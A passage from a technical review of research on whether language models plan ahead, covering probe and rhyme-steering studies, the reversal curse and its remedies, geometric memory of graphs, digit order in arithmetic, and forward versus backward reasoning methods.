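A model that can write its steps may have little need to work them out in advance. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* on 12 kinds of problem, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the final answer from a model's internal vectors at each point in its chain of thought.

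One task asks whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. The model can read the whole list before it starts to write, so it could count in advance. But the probe stayed at chance until the written count was nearly finished. Its accuracy rose from 51 per cent after the second-to-last digit to 97 per cent after the last for the smaller model, and from 51 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

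In another task, closer to the graph puzzles, the model reads a list of edges that form either one large loop or two smaller ones and has to decide whether two nodes are on the same loop. The probe for the smaller model detected the answer only when the written steps had completed a path or a loop. These models showed no sign of an early answer or a complete hidden route. However, the task does not test the hard direction, because a loop has no junctions.

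On general-knowledge questions, the probe often did better than chance from the first few tokens, but it was less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond immediately. Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that these early signals reflect a rough impression of the answer rather than a finished chain of reasoning.

They also tried to predict the words of the chain itself. The probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy was lower for tokens further ahead. The decline was smaller on tasks with a repetitive format. A probe can miss information that the network stores in an unfamiliar form, so these results cannot rule out hidden planning. But they suggest that a model usually does the detailed work in the written steps.

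### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Looking ahead is more useful when a model writes rhymed verse, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead there naturally. The prompt doesn't name that word, so a model that represented it early would have had to work it out itself.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activity into *features*, patterns they could match to particular words or ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

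The researchers then changed those features. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model more likely to end the line with "habit", and the earlier words changed to fit. In 25 other poems, they added features for an unrelated word, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, such changes affected the last word only when made at the line break.

The "rabbit" features also helped the model choose "like" earlier in the line by activating features for comparisons, which shows that the planned ending influenced the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as reasoning backward from the target, but the evidence covers only one step, from the planned ending to a suitable phrase. It does not show that the model found "starving" first, then "a", then "like". The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either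 because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It uses "forward planning" for forming a representation of the goal in advance and "backward planning" for using that representation to choose the words leading up to it. Both happen while the model writes from left to right, and neither term refers to the order in which the model works out intermediate steps.

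Their method takes the average internal vector at the end of lines that rhyme with one word and subtracts the average for another rhyme. Adding the difference at a single position can change the rhyme of the next line. Without steering, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

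To check that those words led up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete what was left. Every model tested still chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. In a similar experiment with questions, steering models towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" made them more likely to write "a" than "an" before the noun.

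These results support an early goal that influences the next words, but how strongly they do so depends on where the steering was applied. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, but the network has to represent that word's sound there anyway. The model could retrieve the sound only when it produces the rhyme, without setting a goal earlier. The effect of steering at the line break is harder to explain this way, but it was strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

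Other work on open models suggests that planning at the line break is far from universal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that larger models start the second line with little planning, and that near the end of that line, features that mark a line's end direct the model's attention to the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to look for information about the rhyme. Only the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested showed clearly more of it at the line break than at the first word of the new line.

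A stricter test would look for a whole sequence of hidden steps, as Brinkmann and colleagues did in trees. Researchers could probe the model's activations at the line break for the middle words of the coming line and check whether words nearer the rhyme appear in earlier layers. They could then swap the vectors for these words between poems that have the same word at the same distance from the rhyme. If the model builds its lines backward, the swap should leave the rest of the line unchanged.

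## Are stored links one-way or two-way?

When a model has memorised a graph's edges instead of reading them in the prompt, it may be unable to use a link backward. A model that has learned to produce 5 after 2 may fail to produce 2 after 5, even though 2 is the only parent of 5.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues found this failure in 2023 with facts about invented people. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. They then asked about the facts in both orders. The largest model gave these percentages of correct answers:

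| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The training data also included other facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this did not help. By contrast, a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt.

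GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker because Berglund and colleagues did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

Reversing a memorised fact is a different problem from reversing a chain whose links are all in the prompt. The chain is hard because the model has to choose between branches, whereas the reversal curse affects a single link, with no branches to choose from. The easier direction can even differ between the two problems, because a model that has memorised only parent-to-child links may be unable to follow the backward path, which is otherwise easy.

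Next-token prediction offers a simple explanation, since training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A but never for predicting A after B. One remedy is to train on each text in both directions, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, keeping chosen parts such as names intact in the reversed copy. Another is to change the prediction task, for example to filling in blanks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which was trained this way, and 0 per cent for the autoregressive model Llama.

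### Why filling in blanks helps

The reversal curse is also weaker in masked diffusion models. The usual explanation is that masking turns "A is B" into "___ is B", so the model learns to predict A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this explanation is incomplete. The reverse question is "B is ___", where the blank comes after B instead of before it, and it is not obvious why training on one order should help with the other.

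They analyse a diffusion model with a single attention layer. When the model fills in the blank, token B adds the following amount to the score for A:

α · Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is the strength with which B supports the answer A, and α is the attention from the blank to B. Many models use *relative position encodings*, which let the distance between two tokens affect how much attention one pays to the other, but not what information that attention retrieves. In such a model, only α depends on B's position. Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), and the model uses the same value to fill in "B is ___". Jeon and colleagues prove that a small gradient step on these stored strengths lowers the error for both word orders.

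The blank must still attend to B from the other side. For RoPE, the most common relative encoding, they prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. They do not claim that the proof's statistical assumptions hold in practical models.

They tested the theory on strings such as d0D, in which a lower-case letter always came before its capital and zeros filled the other places. After training, the models had to produce the lower-case letter when the capital came first. A one-layer autoregressive model never succeeded, while the diffusion model was right 34 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the length of the string. Changing the position encoding had a large effect on strings of ten characters:

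| Position encoding | Same order (%) | Reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 |

An absolute encoding mixes B's position into the information that attention retrieves, so the two arrangements no longer share one stored strength. ALiBi, by contrast, only adds a distance term to the attention score. The results follow the order the theory predicts, although all three models learned the original arrangement almost perfectly.

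When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, a much larger model, on parent–child statements in one order, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose but stayed below that of the forward answer. Their theory does not explain how a model learns that "parent" and "child" are inverse relations, or how it avoids reversing statements that do not hold in reverse.

This theory also does not require a two-way link. The model has a separate number for each direction of the fact, which it shares between positions in the sentence. Y(A, B) helps it find A from B, and Y(B, A) helps it find B from A. Masked training can raise both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B.

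### The identity bridge

An autoregressive model can learn some reverse answers without training on reversed facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds training sentences that connect a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change the solution the model learns.

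The proof concerns a one-layer transformer that gives equal attention to the name and the relation in a question. Its learned weights form a table with a score for each pair of input and possible answer. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result that gradient descent tends towards a table with the smallest *nuclear norm* among those that fit the data. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and is smaller when the rows repeat the same pattern.

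A simplified version with one couple shows why this matters:

```
                input Alice    input Bob
answer Alice         1             x
answer Bob           1             1
```

The fact "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower-left entry to 1, and the two identity sentences set the diagonal entries to 1. The data do not determine x, the score for answering "Alice" when the input is Bob. The square of the table's nuclear norm is

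3 + x² + 2|1 − x|

This is 5 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 at x = 1, so the smallest table contains the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, only the lower-left entry is fixed, and the smallest table has zeros everywhere else.

The full theorem covers two or more couples and requires each correct answer to score higher than every wrong one by a set margin. With forward facts alone, a model asked for Bob's wife gives all the candidate wives the same score. With the identity sentences, it gives Alice the highest score. The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the model does not have to learn that the relations are inverses.

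Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. The model answered nearly 50 per cent of the reverse questions correctly, compared with about 0 per cent after training on forward facts alone. The successful version used sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. Plainer sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. The longer sentence is still true of any married Alice, but it also trains the model to answer a question about a wife with her name.

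The same sentence encourages a shortcut in which a model can copy the name already in the question and answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Ma and colleagues found that the model learned this shortcut within a few training steps, mostly stopped using it, and then slowly returned to it.

Accuracy also fell with longer names, from close to 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers to 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. A reversal may therefore fail for reasons other than a missing link, such as difficulty in recalling a name that spans several tokens.

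### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers in both directions may have stored one fact that it can use in either direction, or two separate associations. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for evidence of each by comparing two ways of training on masked text. In one, the model fills in blanks and can attend to the words on both sides of them. In the other, an autoregressive model reads a copy of the sentence with words masked and then learns to write the complete sentence.

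Many facts appeared in both orders during training, but the test facts appeared in only one. The table shows the percentage of test facts that the models could reverse:

| Facts | Filling in blanks | Masked copy, then sentence | A never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

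Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero. In the last column, A was never hidden in facts of the form "A is B", so the models had no practice in finding A from B and could not do so in the test. Masking alone is therefore not enough, because the model must also be trained to produce A. The identity bridge may meet this requirement indirectly, since the model learns to produce "Alice" from "Alice's husband", though never from "Bob".

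Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors just before they answered each question. Across 20 facts, the vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart on average. Some distance is unavoidable because the model is about to write B in one case and A in the other. But if both questions drew on the same stored fact, their vectors should be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts.

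To look for a subtler connection, the researchers subtracted each reverse fact's vector from the original fact's vector. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between other pairs of facts. The classifier could not tell reversals from unrelated facts for the model trained on masked copies. The classifier mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject for the model trained to fill in blanks.

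Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence only partly supports this, because a linear classifier cannot detect every kind of connection and the researchers did not test whether changing one entry changes the other.

### Memorising a whole graph

Most of these facts are short, separate statements, while a path requires many connected links. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan, Rosenfeld and Kumar studied memorised paths by training and testing each model on one fixed path-star graph with up to 10,000 arms. The model learned the edges as two-token strings. It also learned to write the forward path when given only an arm's end node, followed by blank tokens that allowed extra computation.

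The edge examples covered the whole graph, but the path examples covered only some of the arms, typically 75 per cent. The test used the remaining arms, whose complete paths were not in the training data. A 12-layer transformer wrote the forward path correctly in up to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the graph, and Mamba also succeeded. With 10,000 arms, guessing would succeed once in 10,000 attempts.

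The model could learn the first node of the path even when training left out all the later nodes, so the Clever Hans cheat did little harm here. In the prompt-based task, next-token training without the later nodes fails to teach the model the first node, even on tiny graphs.

The direction of the memorised edges mattered a great deal. The researchers trained models on edges in one direction or both, and tested whether they could write the complete path for unseen arms:

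| Edges in training | Forward path | Backward path |
|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | Fails | Fails |
| Child to parent | Fails | Succeeds mainly on smaller graphs |
| Both | Succeeds | Succeeds, and is generally faster to learn |

The top row shows the reversal curse on a graph. The model has never learned to produce a parent after its child. It probably fails on the forward path because of the first node. Once it has that node, the memorised edges lead to the goal, but finding the node requires some connection from the goal back to the start of the arm.

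The failure in the middle row is harder to interpret because the model has to produce each child after its parent to write the forward path, and it has not practised this on the test arms. It might have chosen the right first node and then failed to continue. Accuracy on the first node alone would show whether child-to-parent edges are enough for the model to make the hard choice.

### A table of links or a map of nodes

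Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success on the forward path by distinguishing two kinds of memory. In *associative memory*, each node has an arbitrary vector, and the network stores the links in a separate table. In *geometric memory*, the vectors themselves reflect the graph, so that closely connected nodes have similar vectors. Let Φ(u) be the vector for node u. In the simplest case, the score for producing v after u is

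associative: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric: Φ(u) · Φ(v)

where W is the table of links.

The earlier graph has the arms S→A→B→C→D, S→E→F→G→H and S→I→J→K→L. If the goal is H, a network that stores the links in a table has to look up G, then F, then E to find the first node. With a geometric memory, it could place all the nodes of the first arm near (1, 0, 0), those of the second near (0, 1, 0) and those of the third near (0, 0, 1). It would then choose the first node by comparing H with A, E and I. The dot product is close to 1 for E and close to 0 for the others, so one round of comparisons replaces three lookups.

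This arrangement can emerge from training on edges alone. Training on the edges F–G and G–H makes the vectors of F and G more alike, and also those of G and H. The vectors of F and H can then become similar, even though no training example contains both nodes. The researchers found that in models trained only on edges, the first and last nodes of an arm had more similar vectors than nodes from different arms. When they froze the node vectors at their random starting values, the transformer failed to learn the path task, even after 50,000 passes through the data.

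The reason networks prefer this kind of memory is less clear. On tiny graphs, a suitable network could learn a table in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry is also no more compact than a table for graphs such as the path-star. In a simple two-layer network with no separate table, the node vectors settled on a few broad patterns that vary gradually across the graph. These patterns are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph's connections. This happened even when the vectors had more dimensions than the graph had nodes. The researchers suspect that transformers combine such a geometry with a table, but they have no full explanation.

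The same method cannot work when every prompt contains a new graph. H may be on the same arm as E in one puzzle and on a different arm in the next, so no fixed vector for H can record its arm. The network has to combine the edges after it reads them. When the graph is fixed, training can gradually build those connections into the node vectors. The forward path becomes easier because the model learns many of the connections before it receives a goal, not because it has become better at searching an unfamiliar graph.

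The advantage is smaller when there are more choices. In a version with a junction at every node before the end, the transformer still did better than chance. It did worse when the test paths came from branches that appeared in no training path.

### Separate facts and shared geometry

The two accounts seem to disagree. Coda-Forno and colleagues find separate entries for the two directions of a fact, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues find a geometry that all the nodes share. In the simplest geometric formula, swapping nodes u and v leaves the score unchanged, so every link is two-way.

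On the large graphs, edges in one direction were not enough for both paths, so the transformers trained on those graphs did not follow that formula exactly. On tiny graphs, however, a transformer developed a geometry from edges in one direction. The researchers do not know whether a transformer needs both directions on a large graph to form the geometry or to retrieve answers from it.

The tasks and measurements also differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. An isolated fact has no chain of neighbours that could draw distant nodes together. Many of the facts used names several tokens long, while each graph node was a single token. Most of the fact experiments fine-tuned existing language models, whereas the graph experiments trained models from scratch. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined vectors deep inside the network just before an answer, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues examined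 the vectors that represent the nodes themselves. Two nodes could have similar vectors even if the network stored the links between them separately.

However, isolated facts can still be stored geometrically. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations each. Each subject's vector came to combine all its answers, and the rest of the network selected the one that matched the question. With 16 relations, the model needed vectors of 128 dimensions to memorise all the facts, compared with 512 when the subject vectors stayed random.

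To test this account, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network, invented a new set of facts and calculated subject vectors that contained the new answers. The network answered many of the new questions without further training. In models too small to memorise all the facts, up to 84 per cent of errors gave the right subject's answer to a different question, compared with 39 per cent with random subject vectors and similar overall accuracy.

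Such a geometry can still be one-way. The vector for Alice may encode that Bob is her husband while the vector for Bob encodes nothing about Alice. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test reverse questions, but their results show that whether a fact is part of a geometry is a separate question from whether it works in both directions.

An experiment could test both by training one network on a graph with isolated pairs as well as long arms. Every node would be a single token, and the network would learn every edge in both directions. Researchers would then swap the last nodes of two arms and retrain the network on only the new parent-to-child edges. In the example, G would now lead to L, and K to H. If the model then gave G as the parent of L, the two directions would share storage. If it still gave K, they would be separate. The researchers would also swap nodes between isolated pairs, and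 check that unrelated links survived the retraining. A second network with frozen node vectors would show how a table of links responds.

If links changed in both directions only in the long arms, the difference between isolated facts and connected graphs would explain the disagreement. If no reverse link changed, the geometry would help a model find the right arm, but the links would still be one-way, which would explain why the large graphs required edges in both directions.

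## Does the asymmetry appear outside path-finding?

In the tree puzzle, researchers can reverse the answer without changing anything else, but other problems rarely allow this. In arithmetic, planning and mathematics, "backward" can mean reversing the digits of an answer, the steps of a calculation or plan, or the question itself. Any of these reversals may also change the prompt, the length of the answer or the work in each step.

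### Adding from the lowest digit

People add long numbers from right to left because carries move in that direction. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, give this example:

349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 + 2 + 2 + 7 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 + 0 + 8 + 0 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
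| Hundreds | 3 + 1 + 3 + 9 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

A model that writes the lowest digit first produces 0471. Each digit depends on one column and the carry from the previous column, which the model can recover from its own output. For instance, the tens digits add up to 12 and the model wrote 4, so the total with the incoming carry was 14 and the carry to the hundreds column is 1.

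When a sum is written in the ordinary order, its first digit can depend on every column. For example, 349 + 102 + 382 + 167 is 1000, but replacing 167 with 166 gives 999, so a change in the last column can alter every digit. The ordinary order therefore resembles the forward path through a tree, where the first step may take several lookups, and the reversed order resembles the backward path.

Early results fitted this comparison. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues found that small models learned addition from fewer examples when they wrote the digits of the answer in reverse. Bachmann and Nagarajan's GPT-Mini also learned three-digit addition fastest that way.

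Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a six-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters on one million sums of four numbers, each between 0 and 999, and changed only the order of the digits in the answer. The model converged faster with the digits in their ordinary order. In both orders, it learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. Larger models and a pretrained model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern.

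### Why the highest digit is easier to learn

A rough estimate is usually enough to find the highest digit. In the worked sum, the hundreds digits add up to 16 and the lower columns can carry at most 3, so the thousands digit must be 1. For random numbers of this size, the hundreds digits alone determine the thousands digit in 70 per cent of sums. A model that used only the hundreds digits, and guessed the most likely answer when they weren't enough, would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

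Estimates do not help with the units digit. A model that adds three of the four units digits correctly and ignores the fourth does no better than chance, because the fourth can change the units digit of the total to any value. Zhao and colleagues show this using *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They prove that knowing a hundreds digit of an input helps predict the thousands digit of the sum, but knowing any single input digit does not help predict the other three digits. The parity problem is difficult for the same reason.

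Single digits do become informative once the model knows the carry. Suppose the units column carries 2, so its total lies between 20 and 29. If one of its four digits is 0, the other three add up to at most 27, so the last digit of the sum cannot be 8 or 9.

In the ordinary order, the digits a model has already written help it infer the carry. After writing 17, it can infer that the tens column carried 1, because the hundreds digits add to only 16. In the reversed order, it has to predict the units digit without any higher digits in its context. This is a plausible reason the ordinary order was faster.

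In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the reversed order and left the thousands digit, the easy one, out of the loss. The model writes that digit last, so the other three digits never depend on it. Yet the error rates on those three digits stayed near 90 per cent, the level of random guessing. The model did not learn even the rule for the units digit, which needs only one column, without training on the thousands digit as well.

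The early results may differ because they involved fewer addends. With two numbers, the units column has 100 possible combinations of digits, and each would appear about 10,000 times in a million random sums. With four numbers, there are 10,000 combinations, each appearing about 100 times. The studies also used different measures. Lee and colleagues counted how many examples a model needed, while Zhao and colleagues compared progress during training on a fixed set. When Zhao and colleagues trained on sums of two numbers, the model still learned the highest digit first in both orders. The number of addends might therefore explain which order is faster, but not which digit the model learns first.

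Single-digit multiplication supports the mutual information account. In problems such as 345901 × 8 = 2767208, the model learned the units digit early, alongside the highest digits. One input digit can give information about the product's units digit, because if either factor ends in an even digit, the product does too.

These results fit the training-signal explanation better than the others. Addition has no branches to search, and a model trained from scratch on sums has learned nothing from ordinary text. Reversing the digits makes each step more local, but a local step can still be hard to learn if training doesn't reward getting part of it right.

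### Calculating from either end of a chain

Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, reversed the steps of a calculation instead of the digits of its result. Here is a shortened version of one of their problems:

- The number of whelks is 1.
- The number of celery is the number of whelks times 3.
- The number of cats is the number of celery times 4.
- The number of harps is the number of cats times 2.
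- The number of chairs is the number of harps minus 1.

The question asks for the number of chairs. All calculations are modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The real prompts shuffle the statements and add irrelevant ones. A model can work from the whelks to the chairs or from the chairs to the whelks:

| Step | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | celery = 1 × 3 = 3 | chairs = harps − 1 |
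| 2 | cats = 3 × 4 = 12 | chairs = 2 × cats − 1 |
| 3 | harps = 12 × 2 = 24 = 1 | chairs = 8 × celery − 1 |
| 4 | chairs = 1 − 1 = 0 | chairs = 24 × whelks − 1 = 1 − 1 = 0 |

The chain has no junctions, so the model needs only one statement for each step in either direction. The branching explanation therefore predicts no difference between the two directions.

In a third order, which Matsutani and colleagues call hierarchical, the model splits the chain into parts, works on each part separately and then combines the results. It might first find that there are 12 cats, then that the number of chairs is twice the number of cats minus 1, and then combine the two to get the number of chairs.

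Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were fine-tuned on between 6,000 and 384,000 examples of problems with 8 and 16 operations, then tested on problems with 32, 64 and 128 operations. Both the forward and backward orders carried over to the longer problems, but the backward order needed more training data. The hierarchical order did not carry over.

Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the backward order needs more data because of the text the models were previously trained on. That would support the fourth explanation, but the backward steps also require more work. At each step, the model updates a single number in the forward chain, but an expression with a multiplier and a constant in the backward chain. Problems with only addition and subtraction would make the comparison fairer, because the multiplier would always be 1, leaving only the constant to update.

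The backward chain in their example begins with the number of whelks and only then turns to the goal, the quantity in the question. The full problem gives fixed values for eight quantities, seven of them irrelevant, so the model has to pick out the true starting point before it can work backward.

The failure of the hierarchical order may be the more useful result. Matsutani and colleagues think it fails because the model has to retain several intermediate results and retrieve them later, whereas in the other two orders each step uses the result just before it. For long chains of this kind, keeping dependent steps adjacent seems to matter more than which end comes first.

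### Planning from the goal

In *Thinking Forward and Backward*, Ren, Ichter and Majumdar gave GPT-4o three kinds of planning task. The first was to find the shortest path between two nodes in a random graph of 10 or 12 nodes. The second was to turn one list of numbers into another using a few allowed operations. The third, Blocksworld, was to rearrange stacks of four coloured blocks.

GPT-4o tried to solve each problem in up to three ways. It could plan forward from the start, write the plan backward from the goal, or *flip* the problem by exchanging the start and the goal and then planning forward. In every case it could make up to six attempts before checking its own candidates and submitting one.

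The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with 200 problems per setting. The figures for graphs are averages over three settings. The last two columns show the results when GPT-4o chose at random between two methods for each attempt.

| Task | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Forward or backward | Forward or flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected graphs | 87.5 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.8 |
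| Directed graphs | 68.3 | 29.7 | 68.2 | 74.7 | 85.0 |
| Lists of fixed length | 50.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Lists that can change length | 53.5 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| Blocksworld | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 48.5 |

An easier list task, which every method solved at least 98 per cent of the time, is not in the table.

Ren, Ichter and Majumdar measured how much searching each direction of a graph problem required by counting the steps in a *breadth-first search*, which explores all the nodes at one distance before moving on to the next. GPT-4o generally did better in a given direction when the search took fewer steps that way, as the branching explanation predicts. But its backward plans were worse overall, even though the graphs were random and neither end was systematically easier.

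Much of the gap on directed graphs probably comes from the format of the prompt, which lists the nodes that each node points to. A model can step forward from node 1 by reading one line, but to step backward it has to search every line for node 1. Flipping the graph rewrites the list with every arrow reversed, which puts the information for each backward step on one line. After this change, accuracy returned to the forward level.

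Undirected graphs do not have this problem, because each edge appears in the lines of both its nodes. They also allow a sharper comparison, because the graph and the order of writing are the same whether GPT-4o plans backward or flips the problem. If the shortest path from node 1 to node 3 is 1, 5, 2, 3, it has to write 3, 2, 5, 1 in both cases. Yet it solved 87.8 per cent of the problems by flipping them and only 76.5 per cent by planning backward.

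The correct answers contain the same nodes in the same order, so this gap cannot come from left-to-right writing, which Ren, Ichter and Majumdar suggest as one cause of the weaker backward plans. The difference is in the request, which is for a path "from goal to initial node" in one case and from the initial node to the goal in the other. GPT-4o had probably learned from far more examples of the second kind.

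In the list tasks, backward planning did almost as well as forward planning when the operations could change the list's length, but fell 14 points behind when they could not. A change in length can make the last step easier to identify. For example, one can turn 0, 1, 3 into 1, 0, 3, 1, 0, 3 by reversing the list to get 3, 1, 0, shifting it left to get 1, 0, 3, and then repeating it. The goal is twice as long as the starting list and consists of two identical halves, so repetition is an obvious last step.

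In Blocksworld, flipping was less successful because the goal was often incomplete. A problem might give the starting position of every block but require only that the red block end up on the orange one. When the problem was flipped, GPT-4o first had to invent a complete starting arrangement that met this goal.

Using both the original and the flipped problem beat planning forward alone by 3 to 17.5 percentage points, except on the easiest list task. The paper's summary gives the gain as 4 to 24 per cent, which does not match its table. These gains do not show that either direction is easier, because part of the benefit comes from variety. Six attempts from two starting points produce more distinct candidates than six from one, and GPT-4o can choose among them.

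GPT-4o could sometimes tell in advance which end to start from. It chose the direction that required less searching for 78.5 per cent of undirected graphs and 60.5 per cent of directed ones.

### Backward questions and backward solutions

In mathematics, "backward" can describe the question or the solution. Suppose John has three apples and Emma has two. The ordinary question is how many they have together. In a *backward question*, the total and John's number are given, and the unknown is one of the original inputs, Emma's number. The solver can still work forward from the given numbers and calculate 5 − 3 = 2.

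A *backward solution* starts from what the question asks for, whether the question itself is forward or backward. To find the total, for example, the solver notes that it needs the numbers of John's and Emma's apples, looks up both and adds them. Reversing the question and reversing the solution are independent, and they can be difficult for different reasons. A backward question may require a harder operation, such as factoring instead of multiplying, even if the solution runs from the given facts to the answer.

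*Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (2024; NAACL 2025) uses backward questions only for training. A larger teacher model writes a forward solution to each problem, a backward version of the question and a solution to that version. The method keeps an example only if the forward solution is correct and the teacher judges the two directions consistent. A smaller student model then learns to solve the original question, to write the backward question and to solve the backward question.

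At test time, the student receives only the original question and reasons forward. Any improvement would show that practice with backward questions helps forward reasoning, not that backward reasoning is easier. The student also learns three things from each problem instead of one, so the additional training could help regardless of direction. *LEDOM* also uses its right-to-left model indirectly, to choose among solutions that another model has written forward.

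### Alternating between the two ends

*Reason from Future* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model solves a problem without changing the question. The model alternates between backward and forward reasoning. It proposes a last step that would reach the goal, treats the situation just before that step as its new goal, and then takes one step forward.

One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With the numbers 1, 2, 12 and 12, the model might propose 12 + 12 = 24 as the last step. It already has one 12, and it can make the other from the remaining numbers, since 2 − 1 = 1 and 12 × 1 = 12.

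The model has to guess the backward step here rather than look it up, because 24 is also 4 × 6, 3 × 8 and 2 × 12. The prompt includes the instruction to "rely on your instincts" when proposing a last step, and a program records failed proposals so that the model can avoid them. The value of working backward therefore depends on whether the model can guess a useful last step.

The table compares the method with Cumulative Reasoning, which builds up results from the given numbers. It shows the percentage of puzzles solved and the average number of positions each method visited:

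| Model | Method | Solved (%) | Positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Cumulative Reasoning | 19 | 89.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Alternating | 89 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4 | Cumulative Reasoning | 94 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4 | Alternating | 95 | 9.3 |

The gain was much larger for the small model than for GPT-4, which improved by only one percentage point and visited few unnecessary positions even when it worked forward. A goal may help mainly by stopping a weaker model from trying unpromising combinations.

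On school mathematics, Xu, Zheng and colleagues also tested a version that writes the whole backward chain before it calculates anything. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave these percentages of correct answers on GSM8K:

| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole backward chain first | 69.8 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 75.6 |
| Plan of smaller problems first, then solutions | 79.5 |
| Alternating backward and forward steps | 83.8 |

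Writing the complete backward chain first performed worst of the four methods. It resembles the two-stage solution to the tree puzzle, but there each backward step is a lookup in the prompt. In a word problem, the model has to work out from an informal description which quantities it will need. Xu, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a long backward chain goes wrong because no forward steps supply new information.

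One example shows what a backward step contributes. Jon finishes a triathlon in 170 minutes and beats James by 10. James takes 36 minutes for the swim and 85 for the bike ride, and the problem is to find how long he runs. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model subtracted the 10 minutes instead of adding them and got 39 minutes for the run. With the alternating method, it first identified James's total time as necessary for the answer, then calculated that total as 180 minutes and reached the correct answer of 59.

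The alternating method also did better than an ordinary chain of thought on three other sets of mathematics problems, and with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 87.2% to 89.5%. The method uses different prompts from the other approaches, divides the work differently, and checks after each round whether the two ends have met, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of direction.

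### Training a model to choose its direction

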